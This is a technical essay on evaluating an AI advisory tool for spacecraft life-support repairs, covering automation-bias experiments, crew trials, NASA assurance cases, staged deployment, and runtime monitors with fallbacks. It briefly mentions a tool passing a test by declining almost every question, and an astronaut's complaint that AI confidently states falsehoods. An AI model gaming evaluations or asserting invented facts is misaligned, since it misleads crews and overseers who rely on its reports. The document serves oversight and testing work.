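The tool that always answers gets the most questions right and still has the worst score. The penalty of 9 is a choice that should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. For the scrubber tool, declining to answer does little harm because the crew then assumes the time to effect is one hour and starts the repair. In an emergency without such a fallback, a doubtful answer might be better than none, and the penalty should be lower.

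Testers also need to set a minimum share of questions that the tool must answer, or a builder could get it through the test by making it decline almost everything. The test should mix questions that the available evidence can settle with ones that it can't, and report the two groups separately. If a tool declines 40 per cent of the questions in each group, its refusals don't depend on whether the evidence is sufficient.

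## Testing the crew and the tool together

An AI agent may check less carefully when it shares a job with another agent, and an astronaut who works with a tool may do the same. Suppose a tool diagnoses 95 of 100 faults correctly and a crew working alone gets 90 right. If the crew follows the tool's five wrong answers and overrules ten of its right ones, the crew gets 15 wrong, more than either would alone. Testers would miss this if they examined the crew and the tool separately.

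Asking the crew how much they trust the tool isn't enough either, because they may trust a tool that is often wrong, or trust a tool and still check it carefully.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads to two kinds of error in aviation and monitoring work: commission errors, in which people follow incorrect output, and omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Researchers have also found automation bias in people who use AI, but how strong it is seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions. The most relevant evidence for a crew therefore comes from experiments with simulated spacecraft.

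### Wrong advice in a simulated life-support system

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system. The system normally kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide in range automatically. When a valve stuck or a sensor failed, a red light came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid offered a diagnosis and carried out the repair if the student confirmed it.

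The students could check the diagnosis by opening displays of tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each display disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appeared about twice a minute. They therefore had to fit checking around other work, as a crew would on a spacecraft.

The students had practised for about four hours, learned to find seven kinds of fault without the aid, and passed a test. The researchers also told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check every diagnosis before confirming it.

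The aid gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many followed the wrong diagnosis at the end:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4 per cent) |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5 per cent) |

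Seeing the aid fail once seems to have protected people, but the number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. A builder could apply this by deliberately including wrong advice in the crew's training.

The numbers are small, however. If one more student in the second group had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the researchers' own test. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 35 per cent for the first group and from about 1 to 15 per cent for the second. The students also met the second failure within about two hours of the first, so nobody knows whether the lesson would last for months. In earlier experiments with the same kind of aid, between 20 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so the rate can be higher than 20 per cent.

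### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

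A rule that the crew must open every relevant reading would therefore have prevented at most six of the 11 errors. Testers can't rely on a log of opened screens either, because five of these students would have had perfect logs. They should stop the exercise after some decisions and ask the crew what the readings were. A designer could also require the astronaut to enter the nitrogen flow before confirming a diagnosis, and a simple program could compare the entry with the value the diagnosis implies. Nobody has shown that this would work, but a trial could test it cheaply.

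Among the students who worked through all 20 correct diagnoses, one early failure by the aid sharply lowered trust, which then slowly recovered to about its original level. But these students checked carefully throughout, opening 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for students who had not seen the aid fail. Someone who had asked about trust only late in the session might have concluded that the effect of the early failure had worn off.

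### Losing the aid

A tool can also stop working, and a crew that has come to depend on it may then be slower than one that never had it. Lorenz et al. (2002) studied this with a simulated system that controlled a spacecraft's atmosphere. They compared three levels of automation:

| Level | What the aid did |
|---|---|
| Low | Guided the operator through finding the fault |
| Medium | Diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery |
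| High | Diagnosed the fault and carried out the recovery, unless the operator vetoed it |

While the aid worked, operators diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload. The researchers removed it completely on 10 per cent of the trials. Fault finding then slowed more among operators who were used to the medium level than among those used to the high level.

The researchers had expected the opposite, since people who do less of the work might lose touch with it. Based on records of which information people looked at, the explanation may have been that operators at the high level didn't have to carry out the recovery themselves and used the time to examine the fault. Lorenz et al. add that this requires a display that makes the relevant information easy to find.

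An advisory tool is close to the medium level. Builders often limit a tool to advice so that the crew stays involved, and this experiment gives them a reason to check whether the crew does. The experiment is a weaker argument for letting the tool act. Everyone would notice losing the aid, but they may not notice wrong advice, and a tool that carries out a wrong recovery could do damage before anyone vetoes it. An astronaut could also use the spare time for another urgent job instead of studying the fault.

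### Daphne-AT in the laboratory and in HERA

Researchers at Texas A&M University built an assistant called Daphne-AT to help crews with life-support faults. It monitors the telemetry, alerts the crew when a value leaves its normal range, suggests causes and finds the relevant procedure. Most of its answers come from a database that links several hundred components, faults and procedures.

In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues report a test with 12 people, whose average age was 25. Each person tried to resolve five faults with the assistant and five without it, using a virtual model of NASA's HERA habitat. They resolved an average of 4.1 faults with Daphne-AT and 2.7 without it (*p* = 0.002). Their workload score fell from 66 to 46 out of 100 with the assistant.

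*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team then tested Daphne-AT in HERA itself. Each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The crew of four then worked together on six harder faults, split the same way. After the first mission, the team wrote that all results so far, from the laboratory and HERA, showed significant improvements.

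Later results did not confirm the improvement in speed. Texas A&M Engineering reported that Daphne-AT had not significantly affected how long HERA participants took to resolve faults. The participants included NASA engineers and pilots. The university gives the number of participants as 32, in eight crews of four, whereas *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 people on four missions. The larger number may include a second HERA campaign.

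### Why the benefit may have shrunk

Daniel Selva, who led the project, thinks part of the difference probably comes from training and experience. The professionals had spent more time with the assistant and resolved more faults, and the researchers had only a limited number of faults to give them. This is plausible, because advice adds little when a crew already recognises the fault. If he is right, Daphne-AT should still help experienced crews with faults they have never seen, which is where a Mars crew would need it most. A trial could test this by comparing how much the assistant helps with familiar and unfamiliar faults.

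But practice with a tool should also make people better at using it, which would increase the benefit. Other differences between the laboratory and HERA may have contributed.

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) report in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that the software recognised speech much less well in HERA than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. Crew members needed to talk to the assistant while their hands were busy with equipment, but the team dropped the speech interface for that campaign. A crew member holding a filter would have had to go back to a screen for advice.

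The time spent on the repairs themselves may also have hidden a benefit from the assistant. Suppose a repair takes 30 minutes, including six for diagnosis, and the assistant halves the diagnosis time. The crew saves three minutes, or 10 per cent, which ordinary variation between people could easily obscure. Testers should time diagnosis separately from the rest of the repair.

This version of Daphne-AT also could not use anything the crew noticed. If the telemetry fitted both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor, an astronaut could look at the filter but could not tell the assistant what they found. The laboratory version had the same limitation, so this limitation alone can't explain the difference. It may have mattered more to experienced crews, who probably had more useful observations to offer.

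The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the assistant had no effect. The university's account gives neither the average times nor the number of faults that HERA crews resolved, and the team does not appear to have published full performance figures. Crews may have been equally fast but more accurate with the assistant, or it may not have helped them at all. The two tests do show that a builder can't use a gain among students to estimate the gain for a trained crew.

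### Whether explanations help

An explanation could help a crew catch a wrong diagnosis or make that diagnosis more persuasive. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) assigned 30 people to an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults in one session with explanations and one without. They performed better with explanations and reported more trust and confidence.

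A second experiment, reported in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), compared basic explanations, which described each cause's likelihood in words, with advanced ones, which gave a number and a detailed justification. People did worse when the evidence left the diagnosis uncertain, but the advanced explanations helped most in those cases.

A medical study from August 2026 had less encouraging results. It tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors on diagnosing skin diseases with AI. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people trusted explanations written by a language model whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical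 Diagnosis* adds that the doctors did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

The studies don't necessarily conflict. A doctor can examine the skin image directly, so an explanation may do little except make the advice more persuasive. Someone diagnosing a scrubber fault has to choose among dozens of readings, and an explanation that names the important one makes the advice easier to check. Astronauts have more training than the lay people but usually less specialist knowledge than the doctors had in their own field, so neither group's result applies directly to them.

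Explanations for a crew should point to evidence they can check. For example, "the flow through valve 3 has halved since 09:10" is easy to verify, unlike "the overall pattern is consistent with a blockage". Testers should also include convincing explanations for wrong diagnoses. If the tool's advice were always right during testing, any explanation that persuaded the crew to follow it would appear to help.

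It also matters whether people see the AI's explanation before or after forming their own view. HospiMedica reports that people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations first, and suggests having them commit to a first guess. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) cites other studies in which people decided more accurately when they formed a hypothesis first. It may be worth a minute of a crew's time to do this when the time to effect is an hour, but not when it is three minutes.

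### What trust scores leave out

In the 2025 experiment on explanations, the agent's accuracy affected how well people performed but had no significant effect on their trust. People working with the least accurate agent may therefore have trusted it about as much as others trusted the most accurate one. But with only ten people at each level of accuracy, a standard comparison of two levels would reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so accuracy may have had a smaller effect on trust that the experiment missed.

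Daphne-AT's trust scores are also hard to interpret. More than 70 per cent of the laboratory participants considered it reliable and trustworthy. Josan reports average questionnaire scores of 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 for people working alone in HERA and 30.6 for HERA crews working together. The 4.7-point gap between the laboratory and the people working alone is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be due to chance.

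Even a clear difference would be ambiguous. If trust were lower in HERA, experienced people might have noticed real weaknesses, or they might have been rejecting good advice. To tell which, testers need to know whether the advice was right each time and what the person did with it. The published accounts of the Daphne-AT tests in HERA do not mention any planted wrong advice. The high trust scores for Playbook, NASA's scheduling program, have the same limitation.

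Questionnaires are still useful for learning why a crew behaved as it did. If a crew rejects correct advice and reports low trust, better training might help. If it rejects the advice despite reporting high trust, the display may be hard to understand.

### What astronauts want from AI

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a survey sent to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office, whose members take part in simulated missions. Of these 123 people, 27 responded and 25 finished the survey. About 30 per cent of the respondents had been to space.

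She described four situations: managing life support, making routine checks, repairing a failed carbon dioxide scrubber while a backup runs, and responding to a hole in the hull. Nobody wanted AI to make decisions with full autonomy. The most popular role was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, though the preferred role varied with the situation. Nearly everyone wanted humans to be able to override the AI at all times.

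Respondents demanded more of the AI in more dangerous situations. In one situation, 92 per cent wanted it to be free of errors at least 99 per cent of the time. Up to 84 per cent wanted its decisions to be fully explainable. Most would accept only minimal risk from an AI failure in life support, navigation or emergencies, but more would accept moderate or severe risk in scientific experiments.

Their written comments were more varied. One respondent would be more comfortable with an AI that had outperformed humans, even if it could not explain every decision. Another wanted short explanations during an emergency and detailed ones afterwards. A third wanted the flight version frozen to keep it identical to the one on the ground. The harshest comment was that current AI confidently tells lies, and that a "crewmate with that behavior would be deassigned from the flight".

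Anderson gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which assumes a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers, and people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The 92 and 84 per cent figures are so high that most of the group probably wants reliable, explainable tools, but a preference shared by 55 or 60 per cent of respondents could be a minority view in the two offices.

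The survey also measured preferences rather than behaviour. The students in Reichenbach's experiment could reject any diagnosis, but nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail followed a wrong diagnosis. The authority to override protects a crew only if someone notices that the advice is wrong. The survey did not test whether crews would notice, and Anderson recommends experiments on whether they can recognise an AI's invented facts in time.

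All the respondents wanted to help develop and train the AI they would fly with. A builder could use their involvement to show them the tool's failures before launch. But crew members who help choose the planted errors for a trial can't take part in that trial, because they would know what to look for.

### Calculating the joint error rate

A figure such as "99 per cent error-free" describes the tool alone. What matters to the crew is how often they act on a wrong diagnosis. The joint error rate combines three numbers:

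joint error = *w* × *f* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

Here *w* is the share of faults on which the tool is wrong, *f* is how often the crew follows wrong advice, and *r* is how often it rejects right advice. The formula assumes that a crew always reaches the right diagnosis after rejecting wrong advice and always reaches a wrong one after rejecting right advice.

Suppose unaided crews err on 10 per cent of faults. Suppose also that the tool is wrong on 5 per cent, and that the crew follows wrong advice 20 per cent of the time and rejects correct advice 2 per cent of the time. With the tool, the crew errs on 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 2.9 per cent, of faults, a reduction of more than two thirds. Nearly two thirds of the remaining errors come from rejecting correct advice.

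If the tool is wrong on 60 per cent of new kinds of fault and the crew treats its advice as before, the joint error for those faults is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.02, or 12.8 per cent. The crew would then be better off without the tool. If the crew follows only 4.5 per cent of wrong advice, the joint error falls to 3.5 per cent.

The 20 and 4.5 per cent come from Reichenbach's students, and the other inputs are invented. The assumption that crews always recover after rejecting wrong advice is generous. The last column of this table assumes instead that they then err 10 per cent of the time, as unaided crews do:

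| Kind of fault | Tool wrong | Wrong advice followed | Joint error if crews always recover | Joint error if they recover 90 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5% | 20% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Familiar | 5% | 4.5% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| New | 60% | 20% | 12.8% | 17.6% |
| New | 60% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 9.2% |

Under the more realistic assumption, even a careful crew gains almost nothing from the tool on new faults. An overall average would not show this. Under the original assumptions, if one fault in ten is new and the crew follows 20 per cent of wrong advice, the average joint error is only 3.9 per cent, which looks much better than 10 per cent.

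New faults are probably also harder for a crew working alone. Suppose crews err on 30 per cent of them without the tool, and err at the same rate after rejecting its wrong advice. If they follow 20 per cent of wrong advice, the joint error is 27.2 per cent, so the tool reduces errors slightly. Testers therefore can't judge the tool on new faults until they have measured how well crews handle the same faults without it.

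Training can make crews too suspicious of the tool. If it reduces the share of wrong advice they follow to 4.5 per cent but makes them reject 10 per cent of right advice, the joint error on familiar faults is 9.7 per cent, and almost all of the tool's benefit is lost. Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how often students rejected right diagnoses, so their experiment cannot be used to estimate the second rate.

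The formula also assumes that *f* is the same for every fault, which is unlikely. A wrong diagnosis may be obvious when a new fault looks like nothing in the tool's database, but very convincing when the fault resembles one already there. Testers should write test cases for both kinds of fault.

### A trial with trained crews

The numbers in this calculation have to come from a trial with people who resemble the crew. Participants should have the training an astronaut would get before flight, including practice with the tool. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* compares 13 studies of automation bias. Nine found the bias, and the four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own field. A trial with students might therefore exaggerate commission errors, although a tired astronaut may be working well outside their speciality.

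Tests should compare crews using the tool with crews using the best paper procedures that engineers can write, with the same sensor readings and the same amount of training. Otherwise a tool could look good only because it includes a well-written procedure. *Staying Alive*, an experiment in the AMADEE-24 simulated Mars mission, is a useful model. Bhatia, Schirm and colleagues (2024) gave participants procedure manuals for a simulated bioreactor and compared four kinds of support: none, an AI chatbot, a support centre with a ten-minute delay, and both together. Their published summary contains no results.

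Each crew should work with the tool for some faults and with paper for others. Half of the crews should start with the tool and half with paper, so that practice doesn't favour either one. The two sets of faults need to be equally hard, which testers can check beforehand with other people.

**The faults.** With the tool, a crew might get 20 faults over a 45-day mission:

| Faults | What happens | What testers measure |
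|---|---|---|
| 12 | The tool gives right advice | How often the crew rejects it, and how much time it saves |
| 3 | The tool gives wrong advice | How often the crew follows it |
| 3 | The tool raises no alert | Whether the crew notices the fault anyway |
| 2 | The tool stops working | How much slower the crew is than with paper |

The crew should know, as Reichenbach's students did, that some advice may be wrong, but not when. About half of the faults should be of kinds new to both the crew and the tool. One wrong alert could be modelled on the false ammonia alarm of 2015. Lopez-Francos and colleagues describe a power fault at a lunar base in which telemetry alone can't show whether a bad connector is the cause, so a robot has to inspect it. In a trial, the tool could name the wrong cause before the inspection, to test whether the crew waits for the evidence.

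Testers should report the crew's response to the first piece of wrong advice separately, because the crew will probably be more careful afterwards. They could also show half the crews a wrong diagnosis during training, several weeks before the mission. If those crews still make fewer commission errors than the others on day 40, the protection lasts much longer than the two hours in Reichenbach's experiment.

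*Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* covers 45-day HERA missions with restricted sleep. To test the effect of fatigue on crews using the tool, testers could give them similar faults after a normal night's sleep and after a short one, in a random order. Testers need to vary time pressure too, because its effect is uncertain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that earlier findings disagree and suggests that the effect depends on the task. One crew might have ten minutes to deal with a scrubber fault, as in the tool's statement of use, and another crew an hour for the same fault.

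The crew should lose the tool twice during testing. The first loss should come only after the crew has used the tool for several weeks, long enough for dependence to develop. The second should come in the middle of a diagnosis, so that crew members have to work out which of the tool's suggestions they have already checked. Comparing the crew's performance after each loss with its performance on the faults it handled on paper shows whether it has kept its skills.

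To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20 and 4.5 per cent, a trial needs about 70 independent decisions in each of two groups. If each crew of four makes one decision together, the trial needs 140 crews. *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction* explains that a HERA campaign consists of four missions to reach the required number of subjects. With one crew per mission, 140 crews would take 35 campaigns.

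Testers can get most of the data from shorter simulator sessions with 140 pilots, engineers and flight controllers, who each face their first wrong diagnosis alone. The analog missions can then show whether isolation, fatigue and working as a group greatly change the results. Groups need their own test because a second person might catch an error or might assume the first has already checked.

The main measure should be the share of faults on which the crew acted on a wrong diagnosis, reported separately for familiar and new kinds of fault. Testers should also record the loss each error would have caused, how long the diagnosis took, and what the crew could recall of the readings. They should give questionnaires only after the crew has made its decisions, because a question about trust during a fault may prompt someone to check the tool's output.

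The testers should decide before the trial which results would rule out which uses. If crews with the tool do better than crews with paper procedures on familiar faults but worse on new ones, the builder could restrict the tool to familiar faults. The tool would then need to detect new faults reliably, and the crew would need the paper procedures within reach.

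## Approving flight use and monitoring it

Even if a trial shows that crews prioritise repairs better with a tool than with paper procedures, someone still has to decide whether that result is good enough to approve the tool for flight. NASA's crew safety policy uses an assurance case for this kind of decision.

### How NASA's guidance turns evidence into a decision

*Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a process with two main parties, an acquirer, which is a NASA organisation, and the provider it orders a system from. The acquirer first states how much risk it will accept, for example a probability of losing the crew below 1 in 250. The mission must also be as safe as reasonably practicable, so meeting the limit isn't enough if a safer solution was practical. A tool for prioritising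 repairs could outperform an unaided crew and still fail this test if a list sorted by deadline would do better.

The acquirer and provider agree on the required evidence before the work starts. The acquirer might want a 95 per cent probability that a component is 99.9 per cent reliable, or a certain number of hours in a simulator. If "99.9 per cent reliable" means missing fewer than 1 danger in 1,000, the provider needs 2,995 trials without a miss. Agreeing on the number in advance prevents the provider from stopping after 500 successful trials and claiming that is enough.

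NASA's technical authorities, engineers outside the project's chain of command, review the plan and later the case. At the end of each phase, the acquirer looks for gaps in the argument, and one person signs to accept the risk. If later events invalidate part of the case, the provider has to revise it. All of this is guidance, and programmes can adapt its sample requirements.

### A case for ordering life-support repairs

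A builder should not claim that "the crew may use this tool to prioritise life-support repairs when Earth cannot answer in time", because that is a permission only NASA can give. Dezfuli and colleagues advise providers not to claim that their own assurance is adequate, because the acquirer, here NASA, has to judge that. To justify the permission, the builder should instead argue that a trained crew loses less with the tool than with the best paper procedures, and that the remaining risk is within NASA's limit.

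The terms also need precise definitions. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses the example of an insulin pump, where "the pump" means one documented design and "routine use" means use according to the user's guide. Here, "this tool" could mean one frozen version, and "life-support repairs" could mean the faults on an agreed list. If advice takes 55 minutes to arrive and the repair takes 30, Earth cannot answer in time when the time to effect is less than 85 minutes.

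The case might then rest on six sub-claims. Engineers call a fact that would undermine a claim a defeater.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Range:** the tool gives an order only in conditions that the tests covered | Tests inside, outside and at the edges of the agreed range | The list of conditions includes everything that affects a repair | A dangerous combination of readings that are each within range |
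| **Timing:** its estimates of time to effect are calibrated | Planted faults in flight-like equipment, kept out of the training data | Worn equipment fails at the same speed as the test equipment | Its 90 per cent ranges contain the true time in only 70 per cent of cases |
| **Order:** its order loses little more than the best one possible on the same information | Cases written by a separate team, with sorting by deadline as a comparison | The losses and repair times are realistic | A repair takes twice as long in a real cabin |
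| **Crew:** crews choose better with the tool than with paper | The trial with trained crews, including planted wrong advice | The flight crew will check as carefully as the participants did | Crews with the tool do worse on new faults |
| **Fallback:** the crew can cope when the tool gives no order | Timed exercises in which the tool stops without warning | The fallback doesn't depend on the tool's sensors or computer | One power failure disables both |
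| **Version:** the software on board is the software that passed | A digital fingerprint of every file, and old cases rerun on the flight computer | Nobody changes a file without a record | Someone has edited a procedure or compressed the model |

The range, timing and order claims together support the conclusion that the advice is good. The crew claim is needed because good advice helps only if people use it well. The fallback claim covers times when no advice is available, and the version claim connects the test results to the software in flight.

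A defeater doesn't always sink the whole case. Sometimes the builder only has to narrow the claim, for example to familiar faults.

A case can be weak even if each of its six sub-claims is fairly secure. If each had a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only a 74 per cent chance that all six were true. That figure is useful only as a warning, because the 95 per cent values are guesses and the claims aren't independent. A NASA report on confidence in safety arguments found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating such numbers gives trustworthy results. Reviewers would do better to ask which sub-claim has the weakest evidence and what test would strengthen it.

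Hawkins recommends separating the argument about a hazard from the reasons to trust the evidence. For example, "a fixed alarm sounds if carbon dioxide rises" is part of the argument about the hazard, while "a separate team tested the alarm" is a reason to trust the evidence. When a safety case mixes the two, a long account of careful testing can hide the fact that nothing controls one of the hazards.

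### Evidence for a learned estimator

If engineers can't calculate the time to effect from equations, the timing claim may depend on a learned model. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence such a model would need in an aircraft. It concentrates on neural networks that engineers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. An estimator that reads pressures and flow rates could fit that description, but a language model fits it poorly. The paper also doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, so NASA and the builder would have to decide that for each use.

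The evidence starts with a description of every condition in which the model must work. For a scrubber, this might include the cabin pressure, the number of people breathing, the fan speed and the age of the filter. Testers then check that the data cover these conditions in combination, including the extremes.

Faults are rare, so engineers may balance the training data until half of the examples show one. Agogino and colleagues note that this helps a model learn the rare class but makes the data unrepresentative. Suppose a model trained this way gives a reading a 90 per cent chance of coming from a fault, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a fault in flight, the correct odds are 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9 per cent. Engineers have to correct the figure before the crew sees it.

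Testers should measure the model's performance after training and again on the flight computer, using real data where they can. Agogino and colleagues also describe adaptive stress testing, in which a program keeps varying the inputs to a simulated system until it fails. The program might find, for example, that a slow leak combined with a weak fan makes the tool rank the scrubber last. It can find failures the developers didn't think of, but only if the simulator can reproduce them.

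### The risk of collecting only favourable evidence

People who set out to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case (an assurance case about safety). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explains that his official review found the manufacturers had written it without help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew the case existed. It did not properly resolve 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's finding that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

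The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases in general. Hawkins summarises her as arguing that they encourage confirmation bias by presuming that the system is safe, and that people often write them too late to change the design. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that research has shown it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce a case free of this bias. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replies that one of Leveson's papers gives useful reminders of the method's limitations but doesn't show that the method fails, and that the paper relies heavily on the Nimrod example.

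In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, but they add that researchers have rarely managed to measure whether any safety activity improves safety.

The main reply to the criticism is to require a search for counter-evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a documented search for defeaters and a counter-case that argues for the opposite of the main claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly treats a case as incomplete until its team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. Independent reviewers also help, but *Assurance 2.0* warns that they usually arrive near the end. Hawkins therefore has the team challenge each step of the argument before building on it. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but wants operators to have a major role in writing them and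 would rename them "risk cases".

These remedies would probably have helped with the Nimrod, because the fatal risk was already on the list and a reviewer only had to refuse to sign while it remained open. The remedies offer less protection against a danger that nobody has thought of. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that finding defeaters depends on analysts' judgement, which is open to the same bias. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, add that poor records of the search make it possible to game an audit. They propose a card for each objection that records who raised it, which version it concerns, why the team dismissed it and what would reopen it. Two case studies suggest that the cards are workable, but nobody has tested whether they make a system safer.

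NASA could measure how well a review works by planting errors in a copy of the case. Suppose reviewers of the repair tool's case find eight of ten planted errors and 12 real ones. If the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, there are about 15 in all, so about three remain, and more remain if the real ones are harder to find. NASA could also require the builder to register each test before running it, so that reviewers can see the failures as well as the successes.

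### Five stages of use

Even a sound case leaves doubts that only experience can settle. A programme can gain that experience gradually, starting where a wrong answer does no harm. NASA should sign separately for each of these stages:

| Stage | Entry test | What it can show | What it cannot show | What sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past missions | A frozen version passes the ground tests | Whether the order is sensible on the data available at the time | What would have happened if the crew had used that order | It misses a known urgent fault, or needs data that nobody had. It returns to development |
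| Shadow use in Mission Control | Replays meet the agreed limits | False alerts, missing data and refusals on live telemetry | Whether people would use the advice well | False alerts or refusals exceed the limit |
| Advice to controllers | A panel rates its orders at least as good as the controllers' own | How often experts have to correct it | Whether a crew of four would notice the same errors | Controllers act on a dangerous order, or correct the tool too often |
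| Advice to a crew near Earth, with ground checks | Corrections are rare, and the trial with trained crews succeeded | Whether astronauts use the advice correctly in real work | How they behave when nobody checks | The ground has to stop the crew from following a dangerous order |
| Advice under delay | The crew's choices near Earth were good before the ground corrected them | How the tool performs on the few faults that occur | A precise error rate | An error contradicts the assurance case, or a monitor fails |

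As with the reconstruction of Apollo 14's spacewalks, testers who replay a past fault have to keep hindsight out of the replay and the fault out of the AI's training data. A replay can't prove that a different task order would have been better, because the crew carried out only one.

During shadow use, the tool runs on live data, but nobody acts on its output. Controllers should record their own ranking before seeing the tool's, or the comparison won't be valid. A panel can then judge the disagreements without knowing which ranking came from the tool.

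Shadow use measures false alerts fairly quickly. Ninety days without a false alert rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate above one every 30 days. Shadow use provides much less evidence about real dangers, because urgent anomalies are rare and controllers repair faults before the faults do harm. If controllers fix a scrubber after 40 minutes, the record shows only that the time to effect was longer than 40 minutes, which is consistent with estimates of both one hour and six hours.

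Once controllers may act on the tool's advice, their corrections are the most useful data for monitoring it. Suppose the tool proposes 40 task orderings and controllers rightly overrule three. Those three errors might have reached a distant crew, even if nothing went wrong in Houston. Counting only bad outcomes would make the tool appear to have made no errors.

**Advice to a crew near Earth.** Astronauts who know that Houston will check the task order may check it less carefully themselves. The crew should therefore commit to an order before seeing Houston's. Controllers can let a harmless mistake stand for a few minutes and step in at once if the order is dangerous.

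**Advice under delay.** On the way to Mars, the communication delay grows over months. In the early weeks, Earth can still check many of the tool's task orderings in time, so the crew can take over the checking gradually. Far from Earth, going back a stage means waiting for a ground check when the time to effect allows it and using the fallback when it doesn't.

The rules for withdrawing a tool must allow for the error rate NASA has already accepted. If that rate is 2 per cent of rankings, the chance of at least one error in 50 rankings is 64 per cent, so withdrawing the tool after any error would usually mean withdrawing one that performs as expected. At that rate, four or more errors in 50 would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so four is a reasonable threshold for withdrawal. A single error should be enough if it contradicts the case for approving the tool, for example if the tool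 ranks repairs using a reading outside its tested range.

### Monitoring, refusals and the fallback

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks a learned component while it runs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses aircraft landing as its test case, describes monitors of a component's behaviour, inputs and outputs. For the repair tool, an input monitor could check that each reading is recent and within the tested range. An output monitor could be a safety cage, like the one in the ECSS handbook, that rejects a ranking if it leaves out a repair or puts an urgent one too low.

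The monitor can't rely on the tool's stated confidence alone. *GURU* (2026) notes that uncertainty estimates get worse when the inputs differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that most monitors report only whether something has crossed a limit, not the probability of failure. When the monitor raises an alert, the crew should therefore stop relying on the task order, but they won't know how wrong it is likely to be.

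The tool should withhold its task order if an essential reading is missing, out of date or outside the tested range, if two gauges disagree in a way that would change the first task, or if it hasn't finished within its time limit. The display should give the reason, because an astronaut may be able to enter a missing reading by hand.

A simpler system then has to take over. *GURU* describes the Simplex architecture, in which a verified fallback takes control when a more capable but unverified component nears a safe limit. Engineers have extended it to spacecraft autonomy. An advisory tool has no control to hand over, but the display can switch to a list that ordinary code sorts by deadline, using cautious times that engineers set before launch. The display should keep this list until the crew restores the tool, because a reading that hovers around its limit could otherwise make the display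 alternate between the two lists.

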